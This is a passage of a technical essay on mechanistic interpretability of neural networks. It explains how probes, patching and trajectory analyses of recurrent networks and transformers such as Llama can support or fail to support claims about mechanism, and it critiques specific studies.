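# How exploratory observations inside neural networks become validated claims about mechanism

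## What separates an observation from a mechanistic claim?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal workings. Much of the work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which write text by predicting one small piece at a time. While a model processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can record all of them, and they can also overwrite any of them and watch the effect on the output. This makes patterns easy to find, but it is much harder to decide what a pattern shows about how the model works.

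In the philosophy of science, "mechanism" generally means a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces some phenomenon. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) applies this definition to neural networks. A mechanistic claim therefore has to name the internal parts that cause a behaviour and state what each part does and how the parts depend on one another. A description that merely fits the behaviour is not a mechanistic claim, however good the fit.

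### A probe that reads sentiment

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use one as a worked example, with made-up figures. Take texts with the labels "positive" and "negative", run them through a model, save the activations $a$ at layer 12, and fit a logistic regression:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

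Here $w$ is a list of learned weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The probe correctly classifies 92% of texts that weren't used to fit it.

The probe's result shows that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12, meaning that it can be read off with a weighted sum of the activations. It does not show that layer 12 computes sentiment, because an earlier layer may have computed it and the result may still be present. Nor does it show that the model uses this information to predict the next word. The probe's weight vector $w$ also need not be *the* sentiment direction. Many other directions might classify about as well, and if the positive texts were film reviews and the negative ones were complaints about airlines, the probe may have learned the topic instead.

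Past experiments support these worries. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite some in which networks encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require, and others in which a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the information it decoded mattered for behaviour.

### The forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the outline that most later work assumes. The model splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length ranges from hundreds in a small model to tens of thousands in a large one. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, whose "heads" move information from one token's vector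 to another's, and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of artificial neurons that works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token. One run through the stack is called a forward pass.

Each block adds its output to the running vector instead of replacing it. Researchers call that running vector the residual stream. If $h_l$ is its state on entering layer $l$, and $f_l$ is whatever that layer computes, then

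$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

(Attention makes $f_l$ depend on the other tokens' vectors as well, so strictly $h_l$ stands for the whole set.) Writing this out over $L$ layers gives

$$h_L = h_0 + f_0(h_0) + f_1(h_1) + \dots + f_{L-1}(h_{L-1})$$

One can treat this as a sum and examine what each term contributes, or treat the sequence $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_L$ as a trajectory through a high-dimensional space and study its shape.

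The sum does tempt people into a mistake. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as having "a deeply linear structure", and the note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* asks: linear in what? The final state is a plain sum of the layers' contributions, but each contribution depends on the ones before it. Suppose an experimenter adds a vector $v$ to the stream at layer $q$, and let primes mark the states after the change. Then

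$$h'_L = h_L + v + \sum_{l=q}^{L-1}\left[f_l(h'_l) - f_l(h_l)\right]$$

The last term collects the altered responses of every later layer, and no simple formula in $v$ predicts it because the MLPs and normalisation steps are non-linear. Experiments show that adding a direction often changes behaviour in roughly the intended way, but the architecture does not guarantee this. Pushing layer 12 along $w$ might make the model's text more cheerful, or it might do something else.

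The simple formula is also becoming outdated. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a recent language model, describes four parallel residual streams with learned mixing between them. Most interpretability methods assume a single stream, as *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out, and do not transfer directly to such designs.

### Units or populations

Neuroscientists have long had the same choice between parts and whole states, and *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) applied their names for the two views to AI. The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains cognition by particular neurons and the connections between them. The Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it by the states of whole populations of neurons and how those states move and transform, and treats the wiring as secondary. To explain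 how a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is drifting, a Sherringtonian would trace the signal from motion-sensitive cells to the cells that add up the evidence. A Hopfieldian would plot the activity of the whole population as one point and track its movement toward "left" or "right".

For language models, the Sherringtonian line of research is the reverse engineering of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation, and researchers usually assume that it corresponds to a direction in activation space. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that is thought to carry out some behaviour. The other line is trajectory analysis. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) treat the residual stream as a dynamical system, with depth in place of time. They recorded the stream at the last token twice per layer in Llama 3.1 8B, which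 has 32 layers, giving a path of 64 points in 4,096 dimensions. The analogy is limited because each layer of a transformer has its own $f_l$, whereas a pendulum obeys the same law throughout its swing.

The two camps overlap. Zou and colleagues classify their method as Hopfieldian, but it largely extracts directions for concepts such as honesty, which many circuit researchers would call features. Zou and colleagues also argue that circuits cannot fully explain networks, because some networks lose surprisingly little performance when an experimenter deletes an entire layer. That inference seems too quick, because a network with spare components would also survive the deletion, and circuits can include spare components.

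Williams and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that no single level is the right one. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells and find mechanisms at each level. On this view, a population state can be part of a mechanism, just as an attention head can, provided it plays a causal role. Neuroscientists have not settled the question. *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations* (2023), a debate at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference, was about how to bring the two views together.

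### From measurement to mechanism

The same gaps separate an observed pattern from a mechanistic claim, whichever object a researcher prefers. Hu and colleagues list these gaps as five principles that rest on a sixth, about measurement.

The evidence for a mechanistic claim depends on how researchers measure an effect. In activation patching, a standard experiment, they replace an activation from one input with the activation from another and look for a change in the output. The result can vary with how they construct the second input and how they score the output.

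A mechanistic claim also involves a choice of explanatory object, such as a neuron, a feature, a circuit or a population state. Hu and colleagues would have researchers treat this level as a hypothesis instead of assuming, as they tend to, that the phenomenon lies at whatever level their method returned something interesting. In the prefrontal cortex, neuroscientists could still decode task variables after excluding the individually selective neurons, so a study of those neurons alone would have missed much of the organisation. But some single units in artificial networks are both easy to interpret and causally effective.

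The sentiment probe shows that the network contains information about sentiment, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, researchers can decode an object's category from much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. To test whether a system uses information, researchers usually remove or alter it and check whether the later computation changes as expected.

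If intervening on a component changes the model's behavior, the component is causally relevant, but its role is still unknown. When experimenters briefly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, the singing breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers its song. The sudden silencing had disturbed circuits downstream, so the first experiment exaggerated what the region itself contributes. Language models behave somewhat similarly under ablation, the removal of a component's contribution, in that later components partly compensate for the loss. To identify a component's role, a researcher has to specify what operation it performs and predict from that where an effect should and should not appear.

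A mechanistic claim must also explain how the parts work together. When mice prepare a movement, both halves of a motor area show preparatory activity. This could mean that each half works alone, that one duplicates the other, or that they rely on each other. Briefly silencing one half disrupted the activity, but it quickly recovered. When both halves were silenced, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. The contrast between these results supports the conclusion that the halves are partly redundant modules, each able to restore the other.

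The remaining principle is invariance, or how much of the account holds across new training runs, tasks or model sizes. Circuit studies have found cases where the algorithm stays much the same as a model trains or grows, while the components that implement it change. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Their individual features can differ between training runs even though the subspaces those features occupy recur. After a finding like that, the researcher has to reconsider which object to study, so Hu and colleagues recommend applying the principles recursively, in no fixed order. They argue from case histories and don't report any test of whether studies built this way hold up better.

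### What each kind of evidence licenses

Joshi and colleagues sort the same material using the three-level causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their running example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. Here $h$ is the representation at some layer and $y$ is the outcome.

| Level | Question | A positive result licenses | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does $h$ predict refusal? | "Refusal is decodable from this layer" | Whether the layer computes refusal |
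| Intervention | Does setting $h$ to a chosen value change how often the model refuses? | "Changing $h$ here changes refusal under the tested conditions" | Whether this is the only route, and whether it holds for new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On this one prompt, which the model answered, would a different $h$ have produced a refusal? | A statement about that forward pass | Every other prompt |

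An activation $h$ is associated with an output $y$ when $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. Intervention concerns $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$, where *do* marks a value that the experimenter imposes. If $h$ and $y$ have a common cause, $h$ can predict $y$ without affecting it. For example, if an early layer detects violent vocabulary, and that signal feeds both $h$ and the refusal by separate routes, then $h$ will predict refusal very well, but overwriting $h$ will not change whether the model refuses.

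An association can show that information is present in a model, but showing that the model uses it takes an intervention. Showing what roles components play and how they are organised takes several interventions, chosen so that rival explanations predict different results. Researchers choose what to study and how to measure it before they make any of these claims. Whether an effect found in one setting also holds in another is a separate question, called invariance.

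Joshi and colleagues are strictest about the third level, counterfactuals. For a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", a counterfactual question is whether it would have written "Rome" if layer 5 had held its activations for "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method is to infer the background conditions from the actual run, change the one variable, and recompute the result with those conditions fixed. They argue that patching performs only the second step, so most claims the field calls counterfactual are actually interventional.

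It is debatable whether every counterfactual claim about a network needs a causal model. With random sampling switched off, a language model is deterministic, so anyone can rerun the same prompt with layer 5 overwritten and read the answer. That seems to give the counterfactual for the activation itself. But nobody can rerun the prompt with only a concept such as "location" changed unless they know which change to the activations amounts to that. For concepts, the demand for a causal model seems right. Joshi and colleagues say it is still an open research question when overwriting activations, known as patching, coincides with a true counterfactual.

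They also ran a pilot study of how often papers' wording goes beyond their evidence. Language models, with some human checking, graded 186 claims from 50 papers. Of the claims that received a valid score, 53.5% could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supports. Typical cases were a probing result described with the verb "encodes" and a patching result described as "the circuit". The figure falls to 47% if phrases that may just be convention are not counted as overstatements, and the graders agreed only moderately. The study measured wording and does not show that the findings are wrong.

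### Exploration and confirmation

It also matters when the researcher settled on the hypothesis. Exploratory work searches for patterns and generates hypotheses, while confirmatory work tests a hypothesis chosen beforehand, using data that didn't help suggest it. Feest and Devezer, in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, review the standard worry about mixing the two through HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known"), which means finding a pattern and then presenting the same data as its confirmation. The usual safeguard is preregistration, in which researchers record their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the data.

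Interpretability research is prone to this error because searching is so easy. Suppose no layer of a model contains any information about sentiment, and a researcher tries a probe at each of 32 layers, with a 5% chance of a spurious success at each. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one spurious success would be $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or about 81%. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure would be lower, but the researcher has probably also tried several token positions and kinds of probe, which would raise it. Testing the probes on held-out texts does not help if the researcher used those same texts to choose which layer to report. In a confirmatory version of the sentiment study, the researcher would specify layer 12, $w$, and the predicted effect of moving the activations along $w$ before collecting new texts.

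Exploration still has standards. Feest and Devezer describe good exploration as systematically varying conditions, guided by a provisional theory. They cite the statistician John Tukey, who wanted exploratory analysis to describe the structure in data without significance tests. For the probe, that would mean charting accuracy across all layers and many topics and publishing the whole chart, including the uninteresting regions. Feest and Devezer are less enthusiastic about preregistration, because data can support a hypothesis whether or not anyone registered it. That is true, but readers of an unregistered study cannot see how many analyses the researchers discarded.

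Whether researchers chose a hypothesis before running a test is separate from whether the test gives causal evidence. Patching every attention head in turn to find which ones affect the output is exploratory, even though each patch is an intervention. Rerunning the sentiment probe on new texts, at a layer the researcher chose in advance, is confirmatory, but it confirms only an association.

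## What does tracking a model's whole internal state reveal?

Trajectory analysis had its clearest success in recurrent neural networks, which were the usual language models before transformers. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a single state vector, which it updates by the same rule at every step:

$$h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the state and $x_t$ is the vector for the token the network is reading. Because $F$ never changes, the network is a dynamical system, and researchers can analyse it with the standard tools for such systems.

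### Fixed points in recurrent networks

The main tool is the fixed point, a state that the update rule leaves unchanged. Near a fixed point, even a complicated non-linear system behaves almost linearly. If nearby states move toward the point from every direction, it is an attractor and can serve as a memory. If they approach along most directions but leave along one or a few, it is a saddle. A saddle can work as a switch, because it collects states from a large region and sends them to one of two places.

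Letting a network run until it settles will find attractors but not saddles. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, found both by minimising a measure of speed. For a network in continuous time, where $\dot{x} = F(x)$ is the rate at which the state $x$ changes, they defined

$$q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}|F(x)|^2$$

The quantity $q$ is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else. The search starts from many states that the trained network visits and adjusts each one to reduce $q$. Sometimes it stops at a slow point, where $q$ is tiny but not zero. Slow points matter too, because a network that has to hold a number for 30 seconds can store it in a state that drifts only slightly in that time. At each point, Sussillo and Barak then computed the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives $\partial F_i / \partial x_j$. Its eigenvectors are the directions in which small disturbances evolve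 independently, and its eigenvalues give the rate at which each disturbance grows or shrinks.

Sussillo and Barak searched for fixed points in a network of 1,000 units that had learned to remember three bits. Each of three inputs occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse, which makes eight possible memories. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one per memory. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious use, and the other 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. To test whether the network used these saddles to switch memories, Sussillo and Barak picked one transition and raised the input pulse in small steps from zero to full strength. Stronger pulses carried the state closer to the saddle, until it crossed to the new memory. This was an experimental test, but it changed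 the input rather than the saddle itself.

Another of Sussillo and Barak's networks had to report the average of the last two pulses, so it needed to store two numbers. Their search found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. They then replaced the network with a series of linear systems, using at each moment the one for the nearest slow point, and compared the results. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing the new pulse and 0.074 for moving the previous one into the older slot. The linear systems therefore approximated much of the network's computation.

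### A line attractor for sentiment

Those tasks were deliberately simple. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained four kinds of recurrent network on each of three datasets. Their main example is an LSTM (long short-term memory) trained on Yelp reviews. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps.

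The activity of individual units seemed impossible to interpret, so the researchers first explored the network's states using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in the trained network's states, while the states of untrained networks spread over many more. Words such as "amazing" moved the state one way, words such as "horrible" moved it the opposite way, and neutral words hardly moved it.

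This suggested a line attractor, which is a line of fixed points along which a network can store a running total. Maheswaranathan and colleagues made four predictions from this idea. The fixed points should form a line that matches the direction the output layer reads. States should fall quickly onto the line and then stay put. Positive and negative words should have separable effects, and the network should add those effects along the line.

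They located about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve in the expected direction. When they started the network from a randomly chosen state and gave it no input, it almost stopped moving within a few steps. They then linearised the update around each fixed point. In this approximation, a word $x$ that comes $k$ steps before the end of the review contributes

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k \, r_a \, \ell_a^\top J^{\text{inp}} x$$

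to the final state. $J^{\text{inp}}x$ is the word's immediate push. The left eigenvector $\ell_a$ picks out how much of the push enters mode $a$, the eigenvalue $\lambda_a$ is the fraction that survives each step, and the right eigenvector $r_a$ is the direction in which the network stores it. A mode's memory lasts roughly $\tau = |1/\ln|\lambda||$ tokens, so $\lambda = 0.99$ gives about 100 tokens and $\lambda = 0.999$ about 1,000. The slowest mode lasted on the order of 1,000 tokens, the next two about 100, and the others less. As the average Yelp review has about 175 words, only a few modes could carry information from its beginning to its end. In the slowest mode, positive and negative words had effects of opposite sign, neutral words had almost none, and $r_1$ pointed along the line of fixed points.

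This comes close to a mechanistic claim at the level of the population, because it specifies what stores the evidence, what selects it from each word and how it reaches the output. The linearised network also predicted the next state with an error of only about 10%. But the errors built up over a review, and it classified whole reviews much worse than the original network.

A running total ignores word order. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that another mechanism handles phrases such as "not bad", because the gated networks were slightly more accurate than a bag-of-words model, which only counts words. On Yelp, the LSTM scored 95.05% and the bag-of-words model 93.37%. On the IMDB film reviews, however, the bag-of-words model beat all four recurrent networks, so accuracy there gives no evidence of a mechanism beyond counting.

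A follow-up, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), looked for the missing part in a toy language where "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" affected the next four words. It found the line attractor again. The linearised network also had faster-decaying modes, which the paper associates with the two modifiers. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes the generalisation to $N$ classes, where the attractors form a simplex of $N-1$ dimensions, which is a line for two classes and a triangle for three.

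### What changes in a transformer

When a transformer's layers are treated as time steps, the update rule changes at each step, so fixed points lose most of their meaning. Layer 10 might leave a state unchanged while layer 11 moves it a long way. A fixed point of the whole stack would need $f_l(h) = 0$ at every layer, and training does not require such a state to exist. Attractors are also defined by where states end up in the long run, but a 32-layer model stops after 32 steps. Researchers who describe a transformer as having attractors are therefore making an analogy, which needs its own evidence.

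Token positions could instead serve as time steps, since the model applies the same weights at every token. The vector at one position would then be only part of the system's state, because attention heads also read from all the earlier tokens.

Linearisation still works when the Jacobian differs between layers, because each layer has one. We can also still measure the geometry of the internal state's path through the layers, and most studies of transformers have started with that.

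### Sixty-four steps through Llama

Fernando and Guitchounts took the layer-to-layer view in their study of Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the model on passages of 100 to 500 characters from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and analysed 1,000 samples. In each layer, they recorded the state just before the attention block and again just before the MLP, which gave each path its 64 points. They call each of a state's 4,096 coordinates a unit, a term borrowed from recordings of brain cells, although a unit doesn't correspond to any single artificial neuron.

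To measure continuity, they correlated each unit's value at one step with its value at the next, across the samples:

$$r^u_{l,l+1} = \frac{\text{cov}(h^u_l,\, h^u_{l+1})}{\sigma(h^u_l)\,\sigma(h^u_{l+1})}$$

The correlations exceeded 0.8 even in the earliest layers and rose with depth. They were higher across attention blocks than across MLPs, which suggests that attention changed the state less. Fernando and Guitchounts found the continuity surprising because nothing in the architecture favours these coordinates. But blocks only add to the stream, so the design itself produces some continuity.

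Velocity is the length of each step:

$$\|V_l\| = \|h_{l+1} - h_l\|_2$$

The change in the model's internal state from one layer to the next stayed roughly the same size in the early layers and grew most steeply in the last third of the model. The activations also grew with depth, so the later changes were larger in absolute terms but not necessarily in proportion to the state they changed. Successive states pointed in increasingly similar directions.

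Mutual information, which measures statistical dependence whether linear or not, moved the other way. Between successive states of a unit, it fell sharply in the early layers. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that the model gives up complex non-linear relationships for simpler linear ones. That may be right, but the result is odd because the mutual information of two quantities that follow a joint normal distribution is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-r^2)$, which rises with the correlation $r$. The formula in the paper adds up probability densities without multiplying by the width of the intervals, and this sum shrinks when activations spread out, even if the dependence stays the same. If the code follows the printed formula, growing activations could account for at least part of the fall.

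The most striking result concerns rotation. For each unit, Fernando and Guitchounts plotted its activation on the horizontal axis against the activation's rate of change across layers on the vertical axis, and joined the 64 points in order of depth. If $\theta_l$ is the heading of the path's $l$-th segment, the number of rotations is

$$R = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sum_l (\theta_{l+1} - \theta_l)$$

with each difference adjusted so that a heading that passes from $\pi$ to $-\pi$ doesn't count as a jump. Turns in opposite directions cancel. The units made 10.74 rotations on average, often in widening spirals. When the researchers shuffled the order of the layers, 1,000 times for each unit, the average was about zero. They compare the paths to unstable periodic orbits, loops that a system follows for a while without settling into them. The shuffle shows that the order of the layers matters, but it also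 removes the smoothness of any gradually changing quantity, and the next section considers whether smoothness alone could produce the turns.

To study the state as a whole, Fernando and Guitchounts trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it, to reduce each 4,096-dimensional state to two numbers. The average path in this plane curved at first and then straightened, with longer and longer steps. PCA showed that variance was spread over more directions in early layers than in later ones. They mention similar preliminary results for another model, Gemma 2, but don't show the data.

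### Moving the state off its path

The results so far describe the path, but Fernando and Guitchounts also intervened on it. If the path behaves like an attractor, a state pushed away from it should return.

They took the plane of the first two principal components and laid a grid over it, typically ten points by ten. Each grid point $z$ corresponds to a full state

$$x = zV^\top + \mu$$

where the columns of $V$ are the two component directions and $\mu$ is the average activation. They gave the model the line "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that.", overwrote the state at a chosen layer with $x$, and let the remaining layers run. They call this teleporting. Arrows on the grid show where each teleported state went over the next 12 sublayers.

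The results depended on the layer. After teleporting at layer 0, the paths varied widely and often ended far from the normal one. The departures were even larger at layer 31, though the model has almost no layers left to recover by that point. Teleporting at layers 7, 15 and 23 gave paths that stayed closer to the normal one. Fernando and Guitchounts interpret this as attractor-like behaviour, in which the model has stable channels that correct errors. However, they report better recovery in the middle layers in their results, but in the lower layers in their abstract and discussion.

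The experiment is also rather coarse. It puts every teleported state exactly in the plane, which replaces the state's position in the other 4,094 dimensions with the average. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that the model might respond differently to subtler changes, and suggest adding noise or swapping in activations from another input. They measured the effect on later internal states, not on the text the model would write. If the state does return to its path, that shows something about how later layers treat an unusual state, but not that the model relies on the return to do anything. The next section covers other reasons a state might drift back.

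### How each layer treats a small nudge

A Jacobian describes the effect of a very small change to a state, whereas teleporting moves the state a long way. For a transformer layer, the Jacobian is $J_l = \partial h_{l+1}/\partial h_l$. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, again on 1,000 WikiText samples. They also did this for OLMo before training, when it had the same architecture but random weights. Comparing the two versions of OLMo can separate the effects of training from those of the architecture.

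In every model, about 98% of the eigenvalues of the average Jacobian came in complex pairs. Each pair corresponds to a plane in which the layer rotates a small change to its input while stretching or shrinking it. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that trained transformers send information through rotating modes at every depth. The percentage is weak evidence for this, because a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of independent, normally distributed random numbers has on average only about $\sqrt{2 \times 4096/\pi} \approx 51$ real eigenvalues, which leaves almost 99% complex.

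The change with depth is more informative. Fernando and Guitchounts took the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most and measured how much they overlap with the resulting output directions. A score of 1 means the layer mostly stretches nudges in place, while random directions would score about 0.016. In Llama, the score rose from about 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29.

Each block adds to the stream, so $J_l = I + R_l$, where $I$ copies the nudge unchanged and $R_l$ is the block's own contribution. The score for $R_l$ alone stayed below about 0.20 at every layer, while $R_l$'s size relative to $J_l$ fell from 0.963 to 0.518. Fernando and Guitchounts say the low scores rule out copying as the reason for the trend. But their numbers seem to show that copying is part of the reason, because the blocks themselves never become symmetric and copying makes up more of what the later layers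 do. OLMo's middle layers scored 0.95 before training and 0.65 afterwards, so the stronger rotation in those layers came from training.

To follow a nudge through the whole model, Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians together and computed an effective rank:

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the factors by which the product stretches different directions. The result would be 4,096 if all 4,096 directions mattered equally and 1 if only one mattered. It was 6.7 for Llama and 5.9 for Gemma. For OLMo, it fell from about 326 before training to about 42 afterwards, so training concentrates the final state's sensitivity in a small number of directions.

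To find what causes the collapse, they then split each Jacobian into its eigenvalues and a remainder, the non-normal part, through which a nudge in one direction feeds into others. Keeping only the eigenvalues raised Llama's effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4, while doubling the remainder lowered it to 2.5. Replacing the remainder with random numbers of the same total size raised the effective rank to about 216, so the collapse depends on the remainder's structure as well as its size.

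Fernando and Guitchounts made this change to the matrices they had computed, not to the running model, so it isn't an intervention on the model. It shows which part of the linear description produces the bottleneck, but doesn't yet show anything about the model's answers. The description also omits attention to other tokens, because they passed each last-token state through an isolated copy of the block with no other tokens present. They go too far when they conclude that the bottleneck limits how many independent features a forward pass can carry, because a Jacobian describes small changes around one state, and a different input has a different Jacobian.

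Another result from the same study shows why the untrained copy is a useful comparison. Fernando and Guitchounts grouped units whose activations rise and fall together, and found that these groups explained more of the Jacobians' structure than random groups did. This was true at all 32 layers of the untrained model, so the grouping came partly from the architecture. Only after training did layers tend to amplify units that bridge several groups. This tendency was statistically detectable at none of OLMo's 32 layers before training and at 24 by the end. In Gemma, the effect was more often reversed.

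### Length, curvature and the quality of text

A path can also be summarised with a few numbers. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, averaged the states over all the tokens in a prompt and measured the total length and the mean turning angle of the resulting path:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \|h_{l+1} - h_l\|_2, \qquad \kappa_l = \arccos\left(\frac{v_l \cdot v_{l+1}}{\|v_l\|\,\|v_{l+1}\|}\right)$$

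where $v_l = h_l - h_{l-1}$. They used three small models (GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B) and 150 short prompts in five families. Prompts that called for several steps of reasoning had a mean curvature of 0.71 to 0.83 radians, depending on the model, or roughly 41 to 48 degrees. Prompts that only varied the wording of a phrase had 0.27 to 0.31. Analogies fell in between.

As controls, Pandey and colleagues shuffled the category labels, used untrained copies of the models, shuffled the order of the layers, and repeated their plots with three ways of projecting the data. In the untrained copies, the difference in curvature between prompt families fell below 0.05 radians, so the difference depends on training. They suggest that curvature reflects the complexity of the computation. But the families also differ in vocabulary, grammar and subject, and none of the controls tests whether those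 differences explain the result instead. Testing this would require pairs of prompts with nearly the same words, where only one prompt in each pair requires reasoning.

Pandey and colleagues also report that two uses of an ambiguous word, such as "bank", start close together and move apart in deeper layers, ending 5.6 times as far apart in GPT-2. In the caption to their plot of this effect, they describe a ratio of 6.5 as coming from "mock data", so the result needs checking before anyone relies on it. They say that all their findings are observational and that causal claims would require patching.

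Zhang, Dong and Li (2025), in *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*, followed the path from token to token instead. They took the final-layer state at each generated token and measured the average distance between successive states, how clearly the states clustered, and the path's overall topology. Across 1,080 runs with six models, these measures predicted text quality after the researchers controlled for the model and the sampling settings. Shorter steps and clearer clusters went with lower perplexity, meaning that a separate language model assigned the text higher probability.

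Zhang and colleagues interpret the clusters as basins of attraction, but say that the attractors are constructs they infer from behaviour and cannot derive from the model's weights. One of their checks, which compared the clusters with those they got after shuffling the states in time, is hard to interpret because reordering the points of a single path doesn't change how they cluster.

Zhang and colleagues also used the average step length to adjust the sampling settings while the model wrote, which lowered perplexity to 14.6, from 48.5 with fixed settings. This is a practical use of a prediction, but it isn't evidence that smooth paths cause good text. They changed how the model chose its words, not its internal states, and more cautious sampling can lower perplexity by itself.

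### Reading correctness from the path

If paths carry information about reasoning, we should be able to tell from the path whether an answer is right. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and a candidate answer, then tried to predict from the internal states whether the answer was correct.

They first tried simple summaries, including velocity, acceleration, curvature and total length. Velocity did best on Llama 3.1 8B, but no summary worked consistently across benchmarks, and the results on Qwen2.5-14B were even less consistent. This is some evidence against the idea that a single number such as curvature can serve as a general readout, though Pandey and colleagues had proposed curvature as a sign of difficulty, not correctness.

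Damirchi and colleagues then trained an LSTM on the displacements themselves:

$$d_{t,l} = h_{t,l+1} - h_{t,l}$$

for every token $t$ and layer $l$, in order. Their reasoning was that a state contains a lot of lasting information about the words in the text, and that subtracting one layer from the next removes much of it. A classifier that sees only the changes should therefore depend less on vocabulary and transfer better to new tasks. They trained on one benchmark and tested on eight others. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B after training on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions:

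| What the classifier reads | Accuracy on the other benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the middle layer | 70.5% |
| Displacements at one layer, all tokens | 70.4% |
| Displacements at all layers, last token only | 73.7% |
| All displacements, with their order discarded | 73.2% |
| All displacements, in order | 79.3% |
| All raw states, in order | 83.6% |

The order of the steps and access to many layers both help. But raw states did better than displacements in the last row, which complicates the argument for displacements. When Damirchi and colleagues trained on another benchmark, OpenBookQA, displacements scored 76.8% and raw states 69.9%. With a third benchmark, the scores were almost equal. They attribute the OpenBookQA result to factual context in its prompts, which a classifier that reads raw states can pick up on.

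The displacements add up to $h_L - h_0$, so a classifier that kept a running total could reconstruct most of the state. Whether a trained LSTM does this would have to be tested. Damirchi and colleagues acknowledge that the geometric features their classifier uses remain implicit. Their method predicts correctness but doesn't explain it, and they propose patching individual components to see which ones change the classifier's score.

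A later study, *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), argues that motion "under-determines the computation" because the same displacement can mean different things when it starts from different states. It shows, for example, that a statement lands in a different region of activation space after a context that supports it than after one that contradicts it. A classifier that uses only the displacement misses this difference.

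They kept the displacement classifier and added two restricted measures of location. One gives only which of 128 learned regions contains the answer's final state. The other gives the state's direction, but not its length, at six middle-to-late layers. Restoring the whole state would have brought the answer's wording back in. A regression recovered some of that wording from a last-token state ($R^2 = 0.086$) but almost none from what the displacement classifier passed on (0.007). This also suggests that the LSTM did not rebuild the state in practice.

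On reasoning benchmarks not used in training, the combined classifier picked the correct answer 7 to 12 percentage points more often than the classifier that used displacements alone. Making the displacement classifier four times as wide did not close the gap, so the improvement doesn't come from size.

The researchers also retested the earlier method against a probe whose layer they had chosen using validation data. After training on ARC-Challenge, displacements scored 63.2% on new benchmarks and the probe scored 64.1%, so displacements no longer had the large advantage shown in the table above. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table because the benchmarks and the evaluation differ. With each of the other five training sets, displacements still beat the probe, by 3 to almost 13 points.

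The architecture makes it unsurprising that location matters, since a layer computes $f_l(h_l)$ from the state it receives and has no separate access to the last step. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* measures how much worse a detector performs when it ignores location. The study covers only a narrow kind of prediction, in which the detector chooses among supplied answers. It did not test whether moving a state from a region typical of wrong answers to one typical of right answers would change the model's own choice.

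## Which trajectory patterns are artefacts of the analysis?

Researchers can't directly view a path through 4,096 dimensions, so they first reduce it to a flat plot or a summary number. This step can itself produce curves, loops and oscillations. To tell which patterns come from the network, researchers need to run the same analysis on data that lack the proposed mechanism, called a null model.

### Random walks

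The simplest null model for a path is a random walk, in which each state is the previous one plus a random step:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

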